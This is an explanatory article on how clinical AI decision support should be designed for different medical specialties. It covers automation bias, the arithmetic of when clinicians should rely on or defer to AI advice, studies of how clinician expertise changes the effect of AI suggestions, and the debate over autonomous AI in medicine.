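# How the design of clinical AI decision support should differ between medical specialties

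## What clinical decision support does and how reliance on it goes wrong

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information, a warning or a recommendation about a particular patient. Hospitals have used it for decades, often for simple tasks such as checking a new prescription against the patient's allergies. Newer systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) also estimate risks, analyse images and write advice in ordinary language. Whether the software helps the patient depends partly on its accuracy and partly on what the clinician can do with the output when it appears.

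The best way to present a correct warning depends on how long clinicians have to act on it. A trauma team may have two minutes to act on a warning that a bleeding patient uses an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting. With no time to search the record or ring the pharmacy, the team either treats the warning as true and gives a drug to reverse the effect, or carries on without giving one. It needs an alert and has no use for a copy of the prescription. A tumour board, the meeting at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on a plan for a patient with cancer, might receive the same warning a week before it must decide on an operation. Its members can confirm the drug and the dose, find out why the patient takes it and choose a date to stop it. A flashing alert adds almost nothing for them, and a line in the case summary with the prescription attached would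 serve them better.

### The main kinds of decision support

*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes a structure that nearly all such software shares. A base holds either written rules or a trained model along with the available data. An inference engine applies the rules or the model to the patient's data, and some channel, usually the electronic health record, carries the result to the user. The main kinds of system differ in what goes into this structure and what comes out.

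Rule-based alerts check individual entries in the patient's record, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory value or a new order, against IF-THEN rules that people have written, and show a fixed message when a rule is met. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on which decision support programs it regulates as medical devices, gives the example of a program that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. Anyone can read such a rule and see why it fired, but it will also fire when some fact outside the rule makes the warning pointless.

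A predictive score combines many values into one estimate, such as the risk of a heart attack or stroke based on a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood marker of strain on the heart. The formula may come from conventional statistics or from machine learning, in which a program derives the pattern from past cases. The output is a probability or a risk category, not a decision about what to do, so a hospital that wants the score to trigger a warning must also choose the threshold.

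Image analysis software takes in a scan, a photograph or a digitised tissue slide. Similar programs process signals such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. These programs mark a suspicious region, report a measurement or assign a label such as "malignant". The FDA treats software that analyses the image itself as a medical device, but software that works only from the radiologist's written report may not be one. Similarly, the FDA counts a single blood glucose result as medical information but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses the stream falls under device rules.

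Large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text, can take in clinical notes, letters and a typed question. They respond in prose with, for example, a list of possible diagnoses or a treatment plan, often with reasons. Because no designer has fixed the set of possible answers in advance, LLMs are the most flexible kind of decision support and the hardest to test exhaustively. They can also state invented details as fluently as true ones. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, points out that users easily overlook such confabulations.

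Much useful decision support involves no prediction. *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, lists among its tools order sets (ready-made groups of orders for a condition), documentation templates and patient data summaries. But newer kinds of decision support change what the clinician has to judge. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) observes that a laboratory analyser supplies a value for the clinician to interpret, whereas current AI systems supply the interpretation. The clinician must then decide how far to rely on that interpretation.

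### How reliance fails

Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct AI advice. Measuring either requires knowing whether the advice was correct in each case, not just how often clinicians accepted it.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who sees a patient with chest pain and has a newly acquired AI system to advise on diagnosis and treatment. If the system attributes the pain to a strained muscle, and the doctor therefore sends the patient home when he is having a heart attack, she has over-relied on it. Digoxin becomes more toxic as potassium falls, so a prescriber who signs an order for it after dismissing a correct potassium warning has under-relied on the warning.

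Dismissing an alert or recommendation is called an override. Many overrides are sound because many alerts are irrelevant. But after a long run of useless alerts, clinicians may start to dismiss important ones too, a decline in response called alert fatigue. Alert fatigue is one cause of under-reliance, and it may have affected the prescriber in the digoxin case even if they had no particular distrust of the software.

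Over-reliance takes two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, and an omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested for both with medical students using a simulated prescribing system. In the scenarios with faulty support, the system gave no alert for a drug that was dangerous for the patient, and students who missed the danger as a result made an omission error. It also gave a false alert for a safe drug, and students who withheld that drug made a commission error. The terms describe how the clinician responds to the software, so the omission error here meant prescribing a drug and the commission error meant withholding one.

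Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over contrary evidence. ECG machines, for example, often print a diagnosis beside the tracing. If the printout reads "atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm, but the tracing shows a regular one, a doctor who trusts the printout over the tracing is showing automation bias. If she then prescribes an anticoagulant, the bias has led to a commission error. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and some patients received drugs they did not need.

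The systematic review *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) defines the term as "the tendency to over-rely on automation", but writers often also use it for the result, which is following wrong advice. Separating the two is useful because a clinician can follow wrong advice without any bias when all the evidence available to her agrees with it. In that case, better data might save the patient, but urging her to be more vigilant would not.

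Some people with automation bias fail to look for contrary evidence, but Lyell and colleagues also describe a "looking but not seeing" effect, in which users view all the information they need and still accept the wrong advice. A related concept is automation complacency, the unexamined assumption that the system is working properly. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks and when their shift is nearly over.

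### How the output reaches the clinician

Active support appears without anyone asking for it. The prompt that tells an intensive care nurse to take the next glucose measurement is active, and so is a drug interaction alert. Active support is interruptive if work cannot go on until the user answers it, as when a prescriber must either remove the drug or type a reason for keeping it. Passive support waits for the clinician to look it up or open it, like a drug reference or a program that lists possible diagnoses once the doctor has entered the symptoms. (Usage varies. In *The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care*, "passive" also covers messages that pop up but require no response.)

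Passive support does not interrupt clinicians, but it cannot help those who do not suspect a problem, because they have no reason to open it. Active support can reach them, but every message takes up some of their limited attention, whether or not it is worth reading.

Designers also choose, separately, how far the output goes towards a decision. A recommendation gives a diagnosis or a course of action, while information synthesis gathers and orders the patient's data without advising what to do. For a patient who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to an infection, a recommendation might be "probable sepsis, start antibiotics". A synthesis might show the temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results of the past twelve hours on one screen. A ranked list of options lies between the two. Either form can be active or passive, so a summary can open automatically when a patient arrives,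 and a recommendation can appear only when a clinician clicks a button.

Goddard and colleagues list providing information instead of a recommendation among the design choices that may reduce automation bias. Information alone gives the clinician no verdict to defer to, but it leaves her to interpret it, which she may not have time to do. It can also mislead her if an important result is missing from the screen. A recommendation saves her the work of interpretation, but she may accept it without examining it. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, argue that when nobody could assess the basis of a recommendation within a reasonable clinical time, the product has become "decision substitution", however it is labelled.

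### Five working conditions

Which of these designs suits a task depends on the circumstances of the work, and five of them matter most.

Time to decide is the first consideration because it limits everything else a clinician might do with advice. The FDA holds that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user cannot adequately consider other information. Software is excluded from regulation as a device only if, among other requirements, it lets the clinician independently review the basis of its advice. The agency does not accept that this is possible for a critical, time-sensitive decision. In two of its examples, which differ mainly in urgency, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that directs patients with chronic low back pain to conservative care or to a surgeon, but it does oversee a program that does the same for acute back pain after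 an injury.

Incomplete data limits how good the advice can be. Saadeh and colleagues give the example of a discharge algorithm that finds a patient fit to go home with physiotherapy. But the patient cannot walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs, information the algorithm may not have. Sometimes the information is in the record but not in the field the software uses. Sutton and colleagues describe a system meant to ensure vaccination after spleen removal. Its alert depended on an entry in the patient's problem list, but most patients whose records mentioned the operation had no such entry. In both cases, the clinician may know the missing information or be able to ask for it.

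The user's expertise in the specific task is what matters, and professional rank is a poor guide to it. An experienced oncologist, for example, may be close to a beginner at reading an ECG. Users with expertise in the task can form their own opinion and compare the advice with it. Wrong advice may mislead less experienced readers more, though it can also mislead experts.

A clear explanation does not necessarily make advice easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the user verify the advice. A box around a suspicious patch of tissue shows a pathologist something she can judge for herself. A list of the factors that raised a patient's five-year risk, however clear, may give a clinician no way to tell whether the estimate is right. Even when a check is possible, it helps only if someone makes it, which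 is why Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi ask designers to make verification easier without adding to the workload.

The last condition is how soon an error becomes apparent. A wrong decision about an obstructed airway is obvious within minutes, perhaps soon enough to correct. A poor choice of cancer drug may become apparent only when the tumour returns, and even then nobody can be certain that another drug would have controlled it. Slow feedback therefore delays help for the patient and deprives clinicians of experience that could teach them when to trust the system.

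### Six settings compared

The table places six settings on these conditions. Its entries are judgements about typical work, not measurements.

| Setting | Time to decide | Completeness of the data | User's expertise in the task | Ease of checking the advice | How soon an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | Minutes to hours | Low at first: partial history, tests pending | Broad; often a junior doctor sees the patient first | Hard at first, easier as results arrive | Minutes to days; later if the patient has gone home |
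| Intensive care | Minutes to hours, with frequent chances to revise | High for vital signs and laboratory values, lower for earlier history | High, though cover varies by shift | Mixed: staff can repeat a measurement but cannot yet confirm a forecast | Hours to days, often hard to tell from the illness itself |
| Pathology | Usually hours to days | High for the tissue sampled; clinical background may be thin | High, lower outside the subspecialty | Fairly easy: the slide remains available for stains and second opinions | Often weeks to years, unless a colleague reviews the case |
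| Oncology | Days to weeks | Extensive after staging; the patient's priorities may be missing | High | Mixed: guidelines are open to reading, a forecast for one patient is not open to proof | Months to years |
| Primary care | Minutes per visit, but often with follow-up | Low for new complaints: early symptoms, few tests | Broad, with less depth in rare diseases | Hard within the visit, easier through tests or a return visit | Days to years |
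| Prescribing | Seconds to minutes per order | Variable; drug lists are often out of date | Variable, high for familiar drugs | Fairly easy if the alert gives its reason and a reference is at hand | Minutes to months; some errors never cause visible harm |

More time to check a system's output helps only when there is something to check it against. A prescriber with half a minute can look up a maximum dose, but a tumour board with days to examine a survival forecast still cannot confirm it for the patient under discussion.

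Conditions also vary within each row. A pathologist who examines frozen tissue while the surgeon waits has minutes, and an oncologist whose patient develops a fever during chemotherapy faces an emergency. A sprained ankle in the emergency department allows more deliberation than many visits to a general practitioner. Prescribing is not a specialty, since doctors in the other clinical settings do it every day. It is an open question whether the specialty is the right unit of design or only a convenient first approximation to the task.

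## When advice improves a decision: the arithmetic of reliance

A clinician who uses decision support receives right advice on some cases and wrong advice on the rest, so her overall accuracy is a weighted average of how she does with each. Let p be the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of cases in which its advice is right. Let c be the clinician's accuracy when the advice is right, and w her accuracy when it is wrong. Her accuracy with the system, A, is then:

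A = p·c + (1 − p)·w

Under-reliance lowers c, and over-reliance lowers w. Both depend on the clinician as well as the software, and researchers have measured them in mammography readers with different amounts of experience.

### The break-even point

Advice improves her decisions only if A is higher than a0, her accuracy without any advice. Setting A equal to a0 and solving for p gives the AI accuracy at which the system neither helps nor harms:

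a0 = p\*·c + (1 − p\*)·w

p\* = (a0 − w) / (c − w)

In an invented example, a doctor is right 75% of the time on her own, 90% of the time when the AI gives her right advice and 45% of the time when it gives her wrong advice. The AI improves her accuracy only if it is right in more than (75 − 45) / (90 − 45), or about 67%, of cases. An AI that is right in 80% of cases raises her accuracy to 81%, and one that is right in 60% lowers it to 72%. An AI that is right in 70% of cases is less accurate than she is but still raises her accuracy slightly, to 76.5%, because she rejects some of its bad advice.

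The break-even point is sensitive to w. If a better screen helped her catch more of the AI's errors and raised w to 60%, the break-even point would fall to 50%. If she followed wrong advice so readily that w was only 20%, the break-even point would rise to 79%. A 77% accurate AI would then make her decisions worse, even though it is more accurate than she is.

However, the formula treats c and w as fixed while p varies, and they probably are not. People watch a reliable system less closely, so w may fall as p rises. An experiment in which a third of the advice is wrong may therefore overstate how well clinicians catch errors that occur once in fifty cases.

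A low w also doesn't prove over-reliance, because the AI and the clinician may fail on the same cases, such as heart attacks without chest pain. Suppose the doctor above, working alone, would have been right on only 50% of the cases the AI got wrong. Then the difficulty of those cases explains 25 points of the drop from 75% to 45%, and the wrong advice explains the other five. To separate the two effects, researchers have to record what clinicians decide on the same cases without advice.

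Accuracy also counts every error equally. Suppose that in 100 cases without advice, a doctor makes 25 errors, of which 20 are needless admissions and 5 are missed heart attacks. With advice, she makes 19 errors, of which 9 are needless admissions and 10 are missed heart attacks. If a needless admission does 1 unit of harm and a missed heart attack does 10, the total harm rises from 70 units to 109 while her accuracy improves from 75% to 81%.

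### When a check is worth the time

Clinicians can raise w by checking advice before they act on it, but a check takes time. It is worth making when:

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × harm avoided > cost of the minutes spent

The two sides need a common unit, and any exchange rate between harm and minutes is a judgement. The invented cases in the table below measure everything in minutes of ordinary staff time, so a harm of 10,000 is one that a hospital would spend 10,000 staff minutes to prevent. A minute of delay for a bleeding patient matters far more than a minute of staff time, so the table counts it as 100 minutes. The advice is wrong 10% of the time in every row.

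| Invented case | Chance that the check finds the error | Harm avoided | Expected benefit | Cost of the check | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriber looks up a small dose adjustment | 50% | 10 | 0.5 | 1 minute × 1 = 1 | No |
| Tumour board member confirms an anticoagulant a week before the meeting | 50% | 10,000 | 500 | 30 minutes × 1 = 30 | Yes |
| Trauma team searches the record for the same drug | 50% | 10,000 | 500 | 10 minutes × 100 = 1,000 | No |
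| Trauma team reads the date of last supply in the alert itself | 20% | 10,000 | 200 | 1 minute × 100 = 100 | Yes |

The tumour board and the trauma team receive the same advice, with the same error rate and the same harm at stake. A system that made every user search the record before acting would protect the board's patient but endanger the trauma patient. It would also waste the prescriber's time on each small adjustment. The last row shows that even a fairly weak check can benefit the trauma team's patient if it is short enough.

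The left side of the inequality is zero for a survival forecast that nobody can confirm. Conversely, a clinician with a specific reason for doubt, such as a missing kidney function value, should use an error rate higher than the system's average.

### One model at two prevalences

The chance that a warning is wrong also depends on the patients. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom a model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the illness whom it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct, depends on both of these and on prevalence, the share of patients who have the illness:

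positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, and a hospital uses it on 10,000 patients, of whom 20% are ill. It flags 1,700 of the 2,000 ill patients and 800 of the 8,000 others, so 1,700 of its 2,500 warnings are correct, or 68%. If a screening clinic uses the same model on 10,000 people, of whom 1% are ill, it flags 85 of the 100 ill patients and 990 of the 9,900 others, so 85 of its 1,075 warnings are correct, or about 8%.

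Clinicians at the hospital have to look into about three warnings to find two ill patients. At the clinic they have to look into nearly 13 to find one, and on wards where software reassesses the same patients again and again, the false warnings mount up further. Overall accuracy gives no hint of this, since it is 89% at the hospital and 90% at the clinic. (A program that never flagged anyone at the clinic would be 99% accurate.)

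The absence of a warning also means something different in each setting. About 4% of the hospital's unflagged patients are ill, compared with about 0.2% at the clinic, so a hospital doctor who relaxes because no warning has appeared will make omission errors fairly often. The hospital might reasonably start treatment for a dangerous illness after a warning, while staff confirm it, but it should not rule out the illness because there was no warning. At the clinic, a warning justifies little more than another test.

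### Should clinicians defer to a more accurate system?

So far the clinician has made the final decision. If the AI is right more often than she is, it may seem that she should simply follow it. Following every recommendation makes c 100% and w zero, so A equals p, and that beats the clinician working alone as soon as p exceeds a0. But to beat a clinician who takes some advice and rejects the rest, p has to exceed A, which happens when:

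p > w / (w + 1 − c)

For the doctor with a c of 90% and a w of 45%, this threshold is about 82%. If the AI's accuracy is between 75% and 82%, it is more accurate than she is, and the two together are more accurate than either alone. Above 82%, she makes the results worse than the AI's alone. In 1,000 cases with an AI that is 90% accurate, she would correct 45 of the 100 in which the advice was wrong and introduce errors in 90 of the 900 in which it was right. She would still reduce total harm if the errors she corrected were, on average, more than twice as harmful as the ones she introduced.

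There is good evidence that AI now outperforms physicians on some written diagnostic tasks. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 series of LLMs with physicians in six experiments. Five used written cases, and the sixth used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. For each of these patients, o1, the older GPT-4o and two attending (senior) physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three stages of the stay. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing their source, and when asked to guess it, they usually said they could not tell. The table gives the share of cases in which the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

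| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The gap between o1 and the better physician amounts to nine patients at triage and two at admission. (The 2024 preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, had 79 cases and slightly lower scores throughout.) The triage result is striking because so little information is available at that point, but it concerns lists of diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often depend on who needs care first, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. The model and the physicians also worked only from text, so the physicians could not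 use what they would have noticed at the bedside. In a separate set of teaching cases, the model did not list significantly more of the must-not-miss diagnoses than physicians did.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that the paper doesn't analyse where or for whom the model fails. That matters for deference because a clinician can correct the AI's errors only in cases she would get right herself. NDTV reports a more recent study in *Nature* in which an AI system called Mira correctly diagnosed 87.1% of more than 500 emergency cases from health records, compared with 78.1% for a panel of physicians. Like the Boston results, these favour the AI but don't show where or for whom it fails.

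The Boston study gives no values for c or w because no physician in it worked with o1, but it includes earlier results for physicians who used GPT-4. On six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for physicians with conventional resources. Physicians gained almost nothing from a much better adviser, which looks like under-reliance. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, GPT-4 alone scored 42%, physicians with GPT-4 41% and physicians with conventional resources 34%. Xing suggests that in this second set doctors may have deferred to the AI without thinking independently. That is possible, but the similar scores of GPT-4 and the physicians who used it can't establish it, because physicians who copied GPT-4 would get the same score as physicians who corrected some of its mistakes and added as many of their own.

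### The dispute over the JAMA essay

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026, argues that AI alone is "likely to be better than physician-only or physician-AI hybrid care" for cognitive work, which it divides into taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. The essay, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, is based on a review of articles published since January 2024. It forecasts that AI will probably be ready to do this work autonomously in at least some settings by 2030.

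The essay's claim about hybrids rests largely on two reviews, which Medical Economics describes in *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that pairing people with AI improved results where the people were better to begin with, but where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone. A review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. Emanuel and his co-authors blame people's tendency to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and they expect physicians' skills to erode as they rely on AI. They concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Two of them also have a financial interest in the outcome: Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online care company that uses AI, and Vinod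 Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

These reviews are consistent with the arithmetic but do not establish it as a general law, because they report averages over particular tasks and interfaces, and c and w can change with both. If the doctor in the invented example learned to reject correct advice in only 2% of cases, the threshold above which she should defer would rise from 82% to about 96%.

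The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, answered the essay on two grounds, one of which concerns what counts as practicing medicine. He told Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), that physicians "have to be in the loop" and that simply performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. The AMA's framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), came out the same week and takes the same position, though it does not mention the essay. It makes physicians responsible for balancing competing risks and for decisions that reflect the patient's preferences and goals.

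Whyte also objected to the evidence. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he said that many of the studies were unblinded simulations, that some did not support the essay's thesis, and that a February 2026 study had found that most patients could not communicate effectively with LLMs. Emanuel replied that the essay makes a forecast about the next four years.

He and Baker-Butler gave a fuller defence in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), a response that the physician Robert Wachter published in his newsletter. They dismiss an Oxford study in which people did badly with chatbots, on the grounds that participants were describing someone else's illness and toned down the symptoms. They also cite a study of 461 real patient visits in which an AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patients with the AI's recommendations available,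 and made worse recommendations than the AI had. This partly answers the complaint about simulations. But the physicians may not have read the AI's advice, in which case the study would show that the AI was better than physicians, but not what physicians do with good advice. Wachter accepts that AI will often do better on a curated set of facts and that doctors may get in its way, but he thinks the essay neglects what else physicians bring to a visit and how much patients value it.

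Whyte's appeal to medicine as an art does not rebut a claim about accuracy, because a doctor's overrides of a diagnostic system can still do more harm than good. However, a patient cannot use a diagnostic score to decide whether a longer life is worth a harsher treatment, and no value of p exists for that choice. The evidence does not yet justify telling clinicians to defer to AI in general, but it does undermine the assumption that a physician's review always makes AI safer.

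A hospital can settle this only one task at a time, by recording each override, finding out later who was right and weighing the harm on each side. That is most feasible where feedback is quick, as in insulin dosing, where glucose readings soon show that a dose is wrong. Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care from physicians.

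## How expertise changes who is helped and who is misled

AI advice can improve a clinician's accuracy only by correcting her errors, and can reduce it only by leading her to abandon a correct answer. Both effects depend on how readily she gives up her own answer when the AI's answer differs. Less expert clinicians have the most to gain from correct advice because they make more errors. Wrong advice can also harm their accuracy more because, although they have fewer correct answers to lose, they tend to give them up more easily.

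In an invented example, a novice and an expert each make a yes-or-no diagnosis with advice from an AI. The novice is right in 60% of cases on her own and switches to the AI's answer in 80% of the cases where they disagree. The expert is right in 85% of cases on her own and switches in only 30% of disagreements. For simplicity, each switches just as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

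| | Accuracy alone | When the advice is right | When the advice is wrong | With an AI that is right in 75% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60% | 92% | 12% | 72% |
| Expert | 85% | 89.5% | 59.5% | 82% |

The same AI raises the novice's accuracy by 12 points and lowers the expert's by 3, even though wrong advice misleads the expert less often. Under the accuracy formula, each clinician's accuracy stays the same when the AI is exactly as accurate as she is. To gain from such an AI, she has to reject wrong advice more often than right advice. If the expert switched to the AI's answer as readily as the novice, wrong advice would lower her accuracy by 68 points, compared with 48 for the novice, so knowledge alone does not protect her.

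### Mammography with planted errors

In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), which Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues measured how well experience protects radiologists from following wrong AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each one, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

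The first two columns of figures below show the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The last two show the results of applying the accuracy formula to those shares, first with 70% of the advice correct, as in the experiment, and then with 95% correct.

| Readers | Advice right | Advice wrong | Overall, AI right in 70% | Overall, AI right in 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 76.7% |
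| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |

The three groups' accuracy was within three percentage points when the AI's advice was right, but the least and most experienced readers were 26 points apart when it was wrong. A hospital that tested the AI only with correct suggestions might conclude that experience hardly matters once the system is in place. The AI's suggestions were right in 70% of the 40 test cases. Only the very experienced readers did better than the system they were supposed to be checking, by barely one percentage point.

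Even those readers went wrong on more than half of the cases with bad advice. However, the experiment included no readings without AI, so it is unclear how many of those errors the radiologists would have made anyway. The AI was also wrong far more often than systems in clinical use are, and no patient's care depended on the answers. With a system that is right in 95% of cases, the gap between the least and most experienced readers shrinks to about four points (last column), provided they stay equally alert.

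### Separating hard cases from bad advice

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) recorded participants' diagnoses before they saw any AI advice, which the mammography experiment did not. In the study, 259 Swedish medical students and primary care doctors looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums and decided whether each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it or showed acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probability scores they believed came from an AI. The scores favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three.

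| Clinical experience | 18 images with right advice: alone, then with AI | 3 images with wrong advice: alone, then with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69%, 83% | 35%, 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 64%, 81% | 40%, 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 67%, 83% | 42%, 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71%, 87% | 56%, 36% |

The three images with wrong advice were harder to begin with. Overall, participants got 41% of them right unaided, compared with 67% of the others. Much of the low accuracy under wrong advice was therefore present before participants saw the advice. After they saw it, accuracy on these images fell from 41% to 25%.

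Hedman and colleagues write that the most experienced doctors were not misled, and their index of automation bias does favour that group. But the group's accuracy on those three images fell by 20 points, more than any other group's. The students lost about half of their right answers and the most experienced doctors about a third, but the doctors started with more. With only three such images, a different set could easily change the order of the groups.

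Participants in the study were also poor at telling good advice from bad. They ended with the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right, but abandoned the correct diagnosis in 54% of cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. Some of this was inconsistency, since they also abandoned 9% of their right answers when the AI agreed with them. Their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% because the AI was right far more often than they were, rather than because they used it selectively.

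In a smaller experiment on brain scans, false AI markings misled inexperienced readers most and appeared not to affect the most experienced. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 cases, some with false AI markings of an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the result for the most experienced group is encouraging but not firm.

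The study that found the largest difference by expertise also has the weakest data. In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians and trainees the records of four children each. For two of the children, software underlined behaviours that matched the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were right in 0% of their decisions and clinicians who had completed their medical training in 67%. But the trainees made only four of these decisions and the trained clinicians six, so one more correct answer from a trainee would have raised 0% to 25%. When the suggestion was right, trainees did slightly better than trained clinicians, 69% to 56%. The trained clinicians might have dismissed good advice, but the difference is only two decisions out of 16 and might be due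 to chance.

### Where experience makes less difference

Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, found that specialists benefited at least as much as their juniors. They asked 231 emergency doctors in Turkey to look for pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, on 20 chest X-rays. After giving an opinion on each image, the doctors saw it again with the AI's output and decided whether to order a CT scan. The researchers counted a case as caught if the doctor recognised it unaided or would order a CT after seeing the AI's output. By that measure, specialists went from catching 63% of the subtle cases to 92%, and general practitioners working in emergency departments went from 50% to 80%.

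That measure overstates the AI's benefit. When unsure doctors asked for a CT, the request counted as a missed case before they saw the AI's output but as a caught case afterwards. Counting it as a caught case both times shrinks the gain from about 30 points to 17 for specialists, 16 for residents and 13 for general practitioners. Specialists still gain the most, but about 30% of all the paired answers were inconsistent with each other, so small differences between the groups mean little.

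The specialists' gain makes sense if they would otherwise have failed to notice the sign. A thin line at the edge of the lung is easy to overlook, but someone who knows what it means can easily recognise it once a box surrounds it. But the AI in this study was right about every image, so the results don't show how well specialists would resist a false box.

Even expert readers can overlook what the AI has missed. Sánchez also describes *Automation bias in action* (2026), in which Taib and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten people who read mammograms for the British breast screening service. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. However, the test set contained an unusually high number of AI errors.

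Research on whether AI helps experts or non-experts more is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Nine found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts to a similar degree, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. In five studies, experts were less inclined than non-experts to agree with the AI, but another five found no clear relationship between expertise and agreement. Two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

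Jackson and colleagues suggest that expertise mainly affects how often clinicians accept the AI's advice, and that how much they benefit then depends on their accuracy relative to the AI's. The invented novice and expert above fit this pattern, which would explain much of the disagreement between studies.

Some of the nine studies that found similar benefits may also have been too small to detect a difference. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found no significant difference in benefit by seniority (P = 0.10), but it included only 42 physicians, none of them junior, so it is weak evidence of equal benefit. By contrast, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from an LLM improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions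 markedly reduced the gain.

### Seniority and expertise in the task

Part of the confusion arises because researchers define expertise differently. Some of the studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed used years in practice, while others compared specialists with trainees or students. Hedman and colleagues grouped participants by years of clinical work but acknowledge that this may not match their experience with eardrums. The autism study grouped participants by whether they had completed medical training, which does not make someone an expert in autism.

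*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* separates the effect of specialty from that of experience. Radiologists and physicians from internal and emergency medicine diagnosed chest X-rays with advice that was always correct. Being a radiologist roughly doubled the odds of a correct final diagnosis, but years of professional experience made no measurable difference.

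The experiment also varied whether the advice included marks on the image. The marks improved non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7% (p = 0.042) and radiologists' accuracy by 3.4%, but the improvement for radiologists was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). This does not establish that the marks helped one group more than the other, because the radiologists' accuracy was already close to the maximum, and the marks appeared to help them substantially on the hardest case.

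### Does training in AI protect clinicians?

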